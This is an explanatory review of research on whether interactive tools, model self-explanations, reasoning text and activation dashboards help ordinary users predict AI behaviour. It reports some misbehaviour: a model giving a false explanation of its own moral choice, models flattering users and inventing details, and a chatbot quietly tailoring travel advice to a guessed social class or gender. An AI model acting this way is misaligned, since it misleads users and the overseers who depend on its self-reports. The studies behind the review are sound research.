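Someone who spends an hour trying prompts on a chatbot will probably feel that they know it better. To find out whether they do, researchers have to test how well people can predict its behavior, and compare them with people who only read about it. Cheng and colleagues made the clearest comparison of this kind, using a university admissions algorithm. People who could interact with the algorithm predicted its decisions better and also felt they understood it better. But the algorithm was far simpler than a language model. In other experiments, people gained confidence without gaining knowledge, or were worse at catching a model's mistakes when they could see how it worked.

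### The admissions experiment

The algorithm is a linear model. It multiplies each of an applicant's 15 attributes, such as test scores and grades, by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₅x₁₅

Here each x is the value of an attribute and each w is its weight. The algorithm uses the score to recommend a strong reject, weak reject, weak accept or strong accept. The researchers trained it on 100 invented applicants that two members of the team had sorted into these four groups by hand.

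The 199 participants were US adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 70 per cent said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. Each person saw either one of four interfaces or, in the control group, only a list of the attributes.

| | Workings hidden | Workings shown |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Browse a fixed set of applicants and the decision on each | The same, with a bar chart of how the weighted attributes add up to the decision |
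| Interactive | Change any attribute and see whether the decision changes | The same, with the bar chart |

The quiz had three kinds of question, and participants earned a bonus for correct answers.

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed attributes | 3 | If "Unnamed Attribute 1" rises from 40 to 70, does the applicant's chance go up, go down or stay the same? |
| Alternative prediction | 4 | Which would help this applicant more, a higher verbal score or a higher maths score? |
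| Decision prediction | 5 | Which of the four decisions will this applicant get? |

The decision questions test forward simulation. The other two kinds are closer to counterfactual simulation because they ask what a change would do.

The averages below come from adding up the figures in the paper's regression table.

| Group | Correct answers, out of 12 | Self-rated understanding, 1–7 | Minutes spent | Trust, 1–7 |
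|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Static, workings hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Static, workings shown | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, workings hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, workings shown | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Cheng and colleagues report that interaction raised scores by 2.06 questions. This figure seems slightly too high, because it matches a calculation that counts the list-only group as part of the static group. The interactive groups got 1.8 more questions right than the static groups when the workings were hidden, and 1.5 more when they were shown. This effect is still large, at roughly 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary). Self-rated understanding was about 0.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, higher in the interactive groups, a difference that is borderline statistically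 significant. So in this experiment, interaction improved people's predictions more clearly than their confidence.

Showing how the algorithm worked had a smaller effect. The paper reports a gain of 1.09 questions, but direct comparisons give gains of 0.8 for the static interfaces and 0.6 for the interactive ones. Self-rated understanding hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the bar chart made people more aware of how complicated the algorithm was, so they felt less confident even as they learned more.

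People's ratings of their understanding were a poor guide to their knowledge in other ways too. People who had seen only a list of attributes got 39 per cent of the questions right, yet rated their understanding above the midpoint of the scale. Participants who were more familiar with technology rated their understanding higher but scored no better. Those with a university degree answered about one more question correctly but did not rate their understanding higher.

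### Did the extra time explain the gain?

People with an interactive interface may have scored higher only because they spent just over four minutes longer on the task than those with a static one. Cheng and colleagues can't rule this out, because they analysed time as a result of the interface but didn't account for it in any of their models of quiz scores.

When the workings were hidden, the interactive group spent 4.2 minutes longer than the static group and got 1.8 more answers right, or about 0.4 per extra minute. The static group that saw the workings spent 2.7 minutes longer than the list-only group and got 1.3 more right, or about 0.5 per extra minute. People therefore gained at least as much per extra minute without interaction. This is what one would expect if the extra time caused the gains, but the figures are too uncertain to establish that it did.

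Adding time to the statistical model wouldn't fully settle the question, because interaction may work partly by giving people more to do. A better test would give everyone ten minutes with the algorithm. The cause may matter less to a designer, because participants could take as long as they liked and those with static pages chose to stop sooner. But participants were paid for correct answers, so a tenant with a deposit to recover might not spend the extra time.

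The timing also makes it unclear whether the quiz measured understanding, because Cheng and colleagues describe participants as using the interfaces to answer it. If the interactive version stayed open, a participant could have entered the applicant from the question and read off the decision, which is a useful skill but doesn't require a mental model of the algorithm. The interactive groups still got only about 60 per cent of the questions right, so most people can't have looked up every answer.

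### Understanding without trust

Neither interaction nor seeing how the algorithm worked changed participants' average trust in it. Their comments suggest why. One participant thought the algorithm was reliable because it considered many factors, but remained "uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Others wanted the chance to argue their case to a person. Explaining the algorithm better doesn't address either objection. Some participants also distrusted the attributes whose names the researchers had hidden for the quiz.

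*Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes an interactive display for a model that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Users could see, for example, that a version of the model that wrongly flags fewer people also misses more of those who do reoffend. The display improved non-experts' understanding of these trade-offs. Almost half of the participants changed how much they trusted such algorithms, but some trusted them more and others less, and a stable average can hide such changes.

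### Why the result may not carry over to chatbots

A linear model is almost ideal for learning by experiment. Each attribute has a fixed weight, so ten extra points on a test add the same amount to every applicant's score. A participant can change one attribute at a time and, in principle, work out the whole algorithm from a few dozen tries. The model also gives the same decision whenever the inputs are the same, and there are only four possible decisions.

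A chatbot's prompt, by contrast, can contain any words in any order, and the effect of one word depends on the others. Replacing "tenant" with "landlord" might change the advice about a stained carpet but not the advice about noise. The same prompt can also produce different replies. People with the best interface still missed more than a third of the questions about a 15-part sum, so there is little reason to expect free exploration alone to teach them to predict a chatbot.

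### When people see more and notice less

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people use its predictions. In four experiments, 3,800 Mechanical Turk participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, the model used either two features of a flat (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions.

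People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary flats, although doing so would have improved their estimates. They reported slightly more confidence in it than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, but this difference did not recur in the second experiment.

The researchers then showed participants a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued this flat at $700,000 more than one of the same size with a single bathroom. People who could see the model's weights had all the information they needed to spot this error, but they were less likely to correct it than people who couldn't see the weights, and their estimates stayed closer to the model's inflated price.

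| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the odd price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to normal US levels | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants received a warning about odd flats | Harmful without the warning; no clear effect with it |

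Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the flat itself. The fourth experiment supports this, because a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms removed most of the difference. The amount of detail also mattered. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model and at estimating prices, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

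These results don't contradict the admissions experiment, because Cheng and colleagues asked participants what the algorithm would decide, not whether it was right. A person can learn to predict a model accurately and still accept its errors. The form of the display may also matter, since people reading the admissions bar chart didn't have to add the figures themselves, while people using the housing display had to multiply and add them.

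### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they know how a bicycle works, or how the tides work, until someone asks them to explain. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. It arises partly because people who can name a system's parts tend to assume they know how the parts work together.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in non-technical users of a model that predicts whether a borrower will miss a loan payment. The model combines 100 decision trees, so no one can easily follow how it reaches a prediction. The researchers used SHAP, a popular tool that divides each prediction among the inputs. If the average risk is 50 per cent and the model gives one applicant 75 per cent, SHAP divides the extra 25 points among that applicant's credit history, education and so on. Participants saw 16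 loan requests in a table, with each cell shaded by its share of the prediction.

Chromik and colleagues watched 40 people use the table and then ran the study online with 107 more. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested them on it. Each explanation covered one decision, but people had to work out the general pattern themselves. Credit history might raise one applicant's risk and barely affect another's, depending on the rest of the application.

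People can still overestimate how well they understand a model after exploring it interactively and reading explanations of it. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik describes an interactive version that let users sort the table, compare each request with the model's usual behaviour and open explanations in plain language. Sixteen people with at least a graduate degree, four of whom had worked with machine learning, explored it for 10 to 15 minutes. Eleven felt they knew at least which inputs mattered most, but only six of those eleven did better than random guessing when they had to predict the model's output for six loan requests. Six of the 16 did worse than chance. The study is small and has no static version for comparison, so it can't show whether interaction helped or harmed.

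Professional training doesn't reliably prevent this either. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used SHAP and a similar tool to look for common problems in models. According to Chromik and colleagues, the data scientists took the displays at face value and failed to use them effectively to find faults in the data or the model. So an ordinary user who finds such a chart clear may well be misreading it too.

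### Experiments with language models

Few researchers have compared interactive and static presentations of a language model. Two recent experiments did so and reached different results, and neither tested whether people could predict a chatbot's replies.

In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) gave 605 US adults an interactive tutorial, the same material as a PDF, or no tutorial. Each person studied one of four topics, with about 50 people in each group for language models. The interactive language-model tutorial let them hide a word in a sentence, see which words a model would put there, and edit the rest of the sentence to see whether the suggestions changed. Before and after, participants answered questions about realistic cases of AI going wrong, such as what the main problem was and how to reduce it.

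Across all four topics, scores after the tutorials did not differ significantly between the three groups. On language models, scores fell in every group, including the one with no tutorial, so the later questions may have been harder. The quiz gave no sign that either tutorial taught people about language models, but both made people feel more knowledgeable. Average self-rated AI literacy rose by 0.21 points on a five-point scale with the interactive version and 0.15 with the PDF. The 0.08-point rise among people with no tutorial could be chance.

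*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for interaction. The paper's website runs GPT-2, an early language model, in the user's browser. Users can type a sentence, watch the model calculate probabilities for the next word, and move a slider that makes its choices more or less random. Ninety people who said they had little understanding of generative AI studied the website, a blog post or a series of videos, then took a seven-question quiz without looking back at the material.

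Users of the website got 73 per cent of the questions right, significantly more than either of the other groups. Video viewers rated their understanding about as highly as website users did, but scored as low as blog readers. One viewer said, "When I got to the quiz, I didn't really remember the details." A designer who relied on ratings alone would have thought the videos worked about as well as the website.

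The quiz's seven questions tested mechanistic understanding, or how a language model works inside, such as why it needs several "attention heads" (parts that track how the words in a text relate to one another). Someone could answer them all correctly and still not know whether a chatbot will miscount the days to a court deadline. The researchers also excluded 38 of the 128 participants, mostly for paying too little attention, so the result applies to people willing to study the material carefully.

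In a newer experiment, *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared a new tool against this website. The tool shows which words a model is closest to producing at each stage of its calculation. Users can also drag part of the calculation from one prompt to another. If they drag it from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower to one about the Colosseum, the model may place the Colosseum in Paris.

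Sixty-one people with no formal background in AI used one of the two tools.

| Average result | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 13 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Mental demand (median, out of 10) | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

The differences in quiz scores and self-ratings point in opposite directions, and either could be due to chance. Both tools are interactive, so the experiment can't show what interaction adds. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52 (1 would be a perfect match). Self-ratings can therefore help identify the better-informed users of one tool, even if they are a poor way to choose between two tools.

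Other new tools have no such comparison. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports that 18 computer science students answered nearly every quiz question correctly after using an interactive display of a model's internal parts. But no one took the quiz after reading a static version, and the questions may have been easy.

### When interaction seems to help

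The admissions result suggests that people learn most from experimenting when they can change one thing at a time and the effect is consistent. For a chatbot, this favours testing a narrow question over exploring generally. A page that lets the tenant switch between "tenant" and "landlord", and shows twenty replies to each version, is much more like the admissions interface than an empty text box is.

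People also seem to need an example of a good question. Both tools in the PatchLens study accepted users' own text, but only PatchLens had a tutorial built around trying one prompt after another. One of its prompts was "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is", which shows that the model's only input is the prompt. Participants later wrote their own versions about a pet and a mother's name. Cho and colleagues added step-by-step guidance to their website after some of the 145 people in an earlier test found it hard to get started. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people learning about language models need guided examples. None of these experiments compared the same tool with and without guidance, but Lincroft and colleagues cite earlier research in which people learned less from simulations when they explored them without guidance.

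More detail helps only if people still pay attention to the particular case. In the housing experiments, people who saw the weights were no worse than others at correcting the model if they had been warned or had first made their own estimate. A chatbot's website could ask the tenant to count the days before showing its answer about a deadline, and display a warning whenever the period includes a public holiday.

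Finally, people need to find out when they are wrong. Chromik and colleagues' participants became less sure of their understanding only after a test, and several of the people who watched Cho and colleagues' videos asked for quizzes or activities during them. Short prediction questions on an interactive model card would do this. The tenant would guess whether the chatbot will get a question right, then see how often it did in twenty tries. A few wrong guesses might make the tenant think less of the card and rate their own understanding lower, but predict more accurately next time.

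## Can users learn how a model behaves by asking it?

A tenant who doesn't know what to test can ask the chatbot, "Do you side with whoever is asking?" How useful the answer is depends on how the system produces it. Some systems translate the question into a test, run it on the model and report the result. In others, the language model describes itself without running a test. In experiments, people have learned how models behave from systems that run tests, though mostly small models that sort cases into two groups. Self-descriptions have made people much more confident in their predictions of a model's behavior but hardly more accurate.

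### From a question to a test

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe a system that answers questions about classifiers that work on tables of data. In their main example, the classifier predicts whether a patient has diabetes from eight measurements, such as age, glucose level and body mass index (BMI). Suppose a nurse asks what it predicts for patients over 30, and what would happen if their BMI were ten points higher. TalkToModel answers in three steps:

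1. A language model translates the question into commands in a small programming language: select the patients over 30, get the predictions, add ten to each BMI, and get the predictions again.
2. Software runs these commands on the patient data and the diabetes model.
3. The software inserts the results into a ready-written template. Here, the model predicts diabetes for 53.2 per cent of the patients at first, and for 69.9 per cent after the change.

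The nurse can then ask "what do you predict for them?", because one command looks up the last group mentioned in the conversation. Other commands look for patterns in the model's errors or for changes that would reverse a prediction.

These percentages come from running the diabetes model, so the language model can't make them up, and anyone with access to the diabetes model can run it again. But the language model can mistranslate the question, in which case the nurse gets a correct answer to a different question. Slack and colleagues' best version produced exactly the right commands for 77 per cent of test questions about diabetes, and for about 65 per cent on two other datasets. Newer language models would probably do better. TalkToModel's replies restate which patients and changes they cover, so an attentive reader can catch some of these errors.

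Some answers are also estimates. To rank the measurements by importance, TalkToModel runs several explanation methods, including a version of SHAP. It then alters the measurements that each method ranks highest, and uses the method whose top-ranked measurements affect the prediction most.

Slack and colleagues tested the system on 45 health workers, including doctors, pharmacists and medical scribes. Only two had any experience of machine learning beyond reading about it online. Another 13 participants had graduate-level training in the subject. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions with TalkToModel and five similar ones with a point-and-click dashboard, in random order.

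| Result, dashboard → TalkToModel | Health workers | Machine-learning practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, leaving out "could not determine" | 75% → 86% | 74% → 94% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 66% → 92% | 63% → 100% |
| Correct, out of all questions (calculated from the rows above) | 49% → 79% | 46% → 94% |

The median time per question fell from 159 seconds to 76. About 73 per cent of the health workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54 per cent of the practitioners. One practitioner preferred to look at the data directly.

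These are large gains in finding facts about a model. But participants could type many of the questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient, into TalkToModel almost word for word. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions whose answers took several steps to look up. Participants didn't have to predict the model's output for a new patient without the tool, so the study doesn't show whether they formed a better mental model.

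### Asking questions or reading a report

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) included that prediction test. Participants, recruited through Prolific, learned about a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Most rated their knowledge of machine learning as moderate or lower.

Participants first made predictions for ten people without any help. Then, in each of ten learning rounds, they guessed the model's prediction for one person, saw the real prediction with explanations, and guessed again after a few of the person's details had changed. Finally, they predicted the model's output for the original ten people.

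One group received the explanations as a static report. The other chose questions from a list, and the answers appeared in a chat window. For example, they could ask what would happen if a person's investment outcome changed and everything else stayed the same.

The two groups began with similar scores, but the group that asked questions predicted the model's behavior significantly better at the end. The groups did not differ significantly in self-rated understanding or confidence. The comparison is fairer than the one in Crisan and colleagues' study of interactive cards, because both groups had access to the same explanations.

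However, Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of their 200 participants. They excluded, among others, people who justified an answer by citing "work-life balance", a random attribute that the model didn't use. Some of these people may have been careless, but others may have misunderstood the model, and the experiment was meant to measure understanding. The result may therefore apply best to attentive learners.

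Participants who asked more questions about individual attributes tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.51), though this may be because more motivated people asked more questions. The best performers typically asked first which attributes mattered most, then what would happen if one of them changed. Both the best and worst performers rated questions about changing an attribute as the least useful, so a designer who removed the lowest-rated questions might remove the most instructive ones.

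### Running tests on a chatbot

A chatbot's prompt has no fixed list of attributes, so the software has to work out which edits to try. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that uses AI agents to do this. CHIVE collects 30 replies to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. An agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects new replies each time, and counts how often the behaviour occurs. A separate AI judge checks whether the results support the agent's explanation.

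In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 replies. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

An investigation costs about $1 to $2 with a leading model. Karvonen and colleagues think many of the written explanations are probably partly wrong, so they rely on the counts. A housing service could count its chatbot's replies to tenants and landlords in the same way. But CHIVE is a research tool, and the researchers tested its results on AI predictors, not ordinary users.

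### When the model describes itself

Without such a tool, the tenant has only the chatbot's own account. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that these accounts can be coherent but misleading, partly because models tend to agree with users and make things up. The accounts can also vary from one try to the next.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give a clear example of a model explaining its own choice falsely. They presented OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

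An explanation can be useful without describing everything that happens inside a model. Researchers therefore judge explanations by counterfactual simulatability, which is how well they help people predict the model's answer when the question changes. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses every prompt containing the word "bomb" and no others. This would be a bad rule, but users could predict every refusal if the model reported it accurately.

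Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tried this test on 28 volunteers, using yes-or-no questions and GPT-4's answers to them. In the first phase, participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the changed version. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. For example, GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. In the changed version, someone had altered the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of real pins.

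With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added facts, such as "this animal is a large wild tiger" | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a term with a related one, such as "car" with "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a word of degree, such as "all birds" to "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
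| Reversed an assumption, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% |
| Rewritten freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Rewritten freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Each type had only 100 questions, so the two-point gain overall and even the six-point gain could easily be due to chance. On questions that reversed an assumption, people did worse than a coin toss whether or not they saw the explanation. GPT-4's explanation for the Oscars was that they differ from pins in shape and purpose, which isn't enough to predict what the model would answer if the shapes matched.

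Participants' comments show that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. But one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

The jump in confidence resembles the illusion of explanatory depth. Practice may also explain some of it, because the phase with explanations always came second. The volunteers were students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, and most used language models frequently, so the results may not apply to the tenant.

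Hong and Roth also had two AI judges make the predictions. On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 points for GPT-4.1. But unlike the volunteers, the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, and much of their improvement came from guessing more often. On one set of questions with reversed assumptions, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy rose from 53 to 72 per cent because it attempted 88 per cent of the questions instead of 64 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell slightly, from 83 to 81 per cent. The judges matched people's predictions only about 60 per cent of the time, so they are a poor substitute for human participants.

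Mayne and colleagues provide better evidence that self-explanations contain useful information, because their AI predictors had to answer every question. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether two patients with slightly different details had heart disease. They measured the share of the predictors' errors that explanations removed:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

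If the predictors' accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the result is 0.30, because explanations have removed 30 per cent of the errors. In the actual tests, explanations removed 11 to 37 per cent of errors. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests some self-knowledge. But in roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation was highly misleading, and all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading it.

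Training may make models better at describing themselves. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of prompt edits, the models became better at predicting whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results. Other researchers try to read a model's activations instead of asking it to describe itself.

### Does it help to read the model's reasoning?

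Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users can often read these steps or, with the largest companies' models, a summary of them. People can easily misread this text, which looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted sentences from two models' reasoning about school maths problems to see which deletions changed a later sentence. In one problem, about James running several 60-metre sprints, the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" changed when they deleted "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", but not when they deleted the earlier sentence that gave the distance.

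Eighty people with university degrees tried to pick the sentence that mattered from four options. They were right 29 per cent of the time, barely better than the 25 per cent they would get by guessing, and nobody got half the questions right. The test is demanding, and a sentence can change without affecting the final answer. But the reasoning may also have little effect on that answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), adding a cue to the prompt raised the share of answers that matched the cue from 37 to 95 per cent. In most of these cases, no single step of the reasoning had much effect on the answer, even if it mentioned the cue.

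Reasoning text could still help people judge whether an answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had 125 high school graduates each judge eight AI answers to university entrance problems in maths, physics and chemistry. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Correct judgments overall |
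|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47 per cent, compared with 42 per cent among those who saw the full reasoning. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text increases false trust. Reasoning helped people accept right answers but not reject wrong ones. People who saw arguments for and against an answer did best on wrong answers, but with only 25 people per group, this advantage is uncertain.

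A larger experiment gives clearer evidence that seeing an AI's reasoning can harm users who know something the AI doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people predict hiring decisions with an AI's help. In the second half, participants also saw a rating of each candidate's personality fit and were told that the AI didn't have it. They agreed with the AI 77 per cent of the time without its reasoning and about 81 per cent with it. The extra rating improved their accuracy by 18 points without the reasoning, but by only 15 to 16 points with it. Some of this gap may arise because the reasoning had already helped a little in the first half. Still, seeing an AI's reasoning could lead a tenant to rely less on their own knowledge that the carpet was stained before they moved in.

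People also miss gaps in reasoning more often than other flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read an AI's reasoning about a moral scenario. They reported an error in 69 per cent of texts with a planted contradiction and 66 per cent of those with an invented detail, but only 39 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16 per cent of the sound texts. Confident wording made people less likely to notice flaws. The tenant could find it harder to notice that a smoothly worded deadline calculation leaves out the public holiday than to notice that it contradicts itself.

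People may not check a model's reasoning even when it is interactive. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes Hippo, a tool that displays a model's reasoning as an editable tree. Participants rarely made edits as the tree appeared, and one explained that the content "made a lot of sense".

### Asking the documentation

A chatbot could also answer questions by searching a model card or test records for relevant passages and having a language model write a reply from them. Imrie and colleagues (2025) propose a related approach in medicine, where a language model lets clinicians use other digital tools through conversation. As with TalkToModel, the language model mainly provides the interface, and a reader can check its answer against the source.

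Such a tool would help people who find a 200-page system card too daunting to read, but it can't supply information that the card leaves out. Even a perfect search of the cards would have answered only about 5 per cent of the Hugging Face questions that Toma and colleagues examined.

Readers may not check sources that are only linked. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, but also evidence that citations can increase trust even when they provide little support. Displaying the cited passage beside the reply would be safer. If the model card has nothing on whether the chatbot favours the person asking, the tool should tell the user so and could offer to run the test.

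## Can a display of a model's internal state help ordinary users?

A chatbot's account of itself may be false, so the tenant might prefer to look at the calculation behind its replies. Researchers have built displays that turn a model's activations into a few labelled readings beside the conversation, such as how empathetic or sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear) the chatbot is. In the largest experiment, people with such a display gave trait ratings closer to the numbers behind it than people without one did. The researchers counted this as greater accuracy, which is justified only if those numbers describe the chatbot's behaviour well.

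### A chatbot's guesses about its user

Chatbots often adapt their replies to the kind of person they seem to be talking to. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Inside the Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Martin Wattenberg compares this to human conversation, where nobody expects the other person to be a blank slate. Wattenberg helped design TalkTuner, a dashboard that displays a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and social class. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how the dashboard works and reports what 19 people thought of it.

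TalkTuner reads these guesses with linear probes. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The x values are the 5,120 activations at one layer of Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, and the θ values are their weights. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a total of 3 gives about 95 per cent.

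Chen and colleagues needed conversations with users of known age, gender and so on to train the probes. They could not find a suitable collection, so they had two language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users. After each user's last message they added "I think the gender of this user is" (or "age", and so on), and trained each probe on the activations at the end of its phrase. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

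A probe can find information that a model holds but never uses. The researchers therefore trained a second set of probes to change the guesses. While the model answered questions, they pushed its activations towards one group or another, such as high or low social class. GPT-4 then tried to tell which of the two answers was for which group. It succeeded for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions, depending on the attribute, so the guesses do affect what the chatbot writes.

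In one example, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's social class to low, it replied that there were no direct flights. A user who saw only the second reply would have no reason to suspect that it depended on a guess about their income.

### What TalkTuner's users noticed

The dashboard sits beside an ordinary chat window. Each user attribute starts as "unknown" and then shows the most likely value with a percentage. Users can fix an estimate at 0 or 100 per cent and have the chatbot answer again. This is like a counterfactual edit, except that users change the model's estimate of them rather than the prompt.

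Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology. They asked the chatbot for a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with the plain chatbot, one with the dashboard, and one with the dashboard and its controls.

After six turns of conversation, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were right 70 per cent of the time for men and 59 per cent for women. Accuracy was much higher, at 94 to 98 per cent, on invented conversations, whose imaginary users probably gave clearer clues.

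The chatbot's guess about a user could explain a reply even when the guess was wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as female. A display of a model's internal state needs to report accurately what the model has inferred, even if the inference is mistaken.

Nearly half of the participants found biased replies, mostly by experimenting with the settings. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set social class to low, and got an eight-day trip. Three got more detailed answers when they set gender to male. Some of these comparisons involve only two replies, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, an ordinary user found the shorter trip within minutes, and Chen and colleagues had not expected it.

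Participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's guesses about them (6.1 out of 7 on average), though five described the guesses as uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. Seeing the guesses could raise or lower trust in the chatbot. Ten people linked their trust to how accurate the guesses were, and finding stereotypes often lowered it. The study did not test whether participants could predict the chatbot's behavior. It suggests that curious, well-educated users can discover biases when they have controls, but not that looking at the readings alone would improve their mental model.

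### How to find a trait inside a model

TalkTuner displays a chatbot's internal model of its user. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn displayed the chatbot's own traits instead. The same MIT Media Lab team tested a live version of this display in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026).

Both displays depend on trait vectors. A trait vector is a direction in a model's activations that goes with a behaviour such as empathy. The team found each one in six steps:

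1. Claude, a model from another company, writes five pairs of opposing system prompts. For empathy, one prompt asks for compassion and genuine care, while its opposite asks for detachment and attention to the facts only.
2. Claude also writes 40 questions that should bring out the trait, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job.
3. The chatbot's model answers every question under every prompt, which makes 400 answers, and the software records its activations.
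4. An AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for empathy. The team discards answers that don't fit their prompt, such as a cold answer to a prompt that asked for compassion.
5. The software averages the activations across each remaining answer, then across all the empathetic answers and all the unempathetic ones.
6. It subtracts the unempathetic average from the empathetic one. The result is the trait vector.

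Suppose a model had only two activations instead of thousands. If its activations averaged (5, 6) on empathetic answers and (2, 2) on unempathetic ones, the trait vector would be the difference, (3, 4).

Subtraction removes what the two groups of answers share, such as the subject of job loss, and keeps every consistent difference between them, including ones the researchers didn't intend. The unempathetic prompt also asks for facts, so the "empathy" vector may partly measure how factual an answer is.

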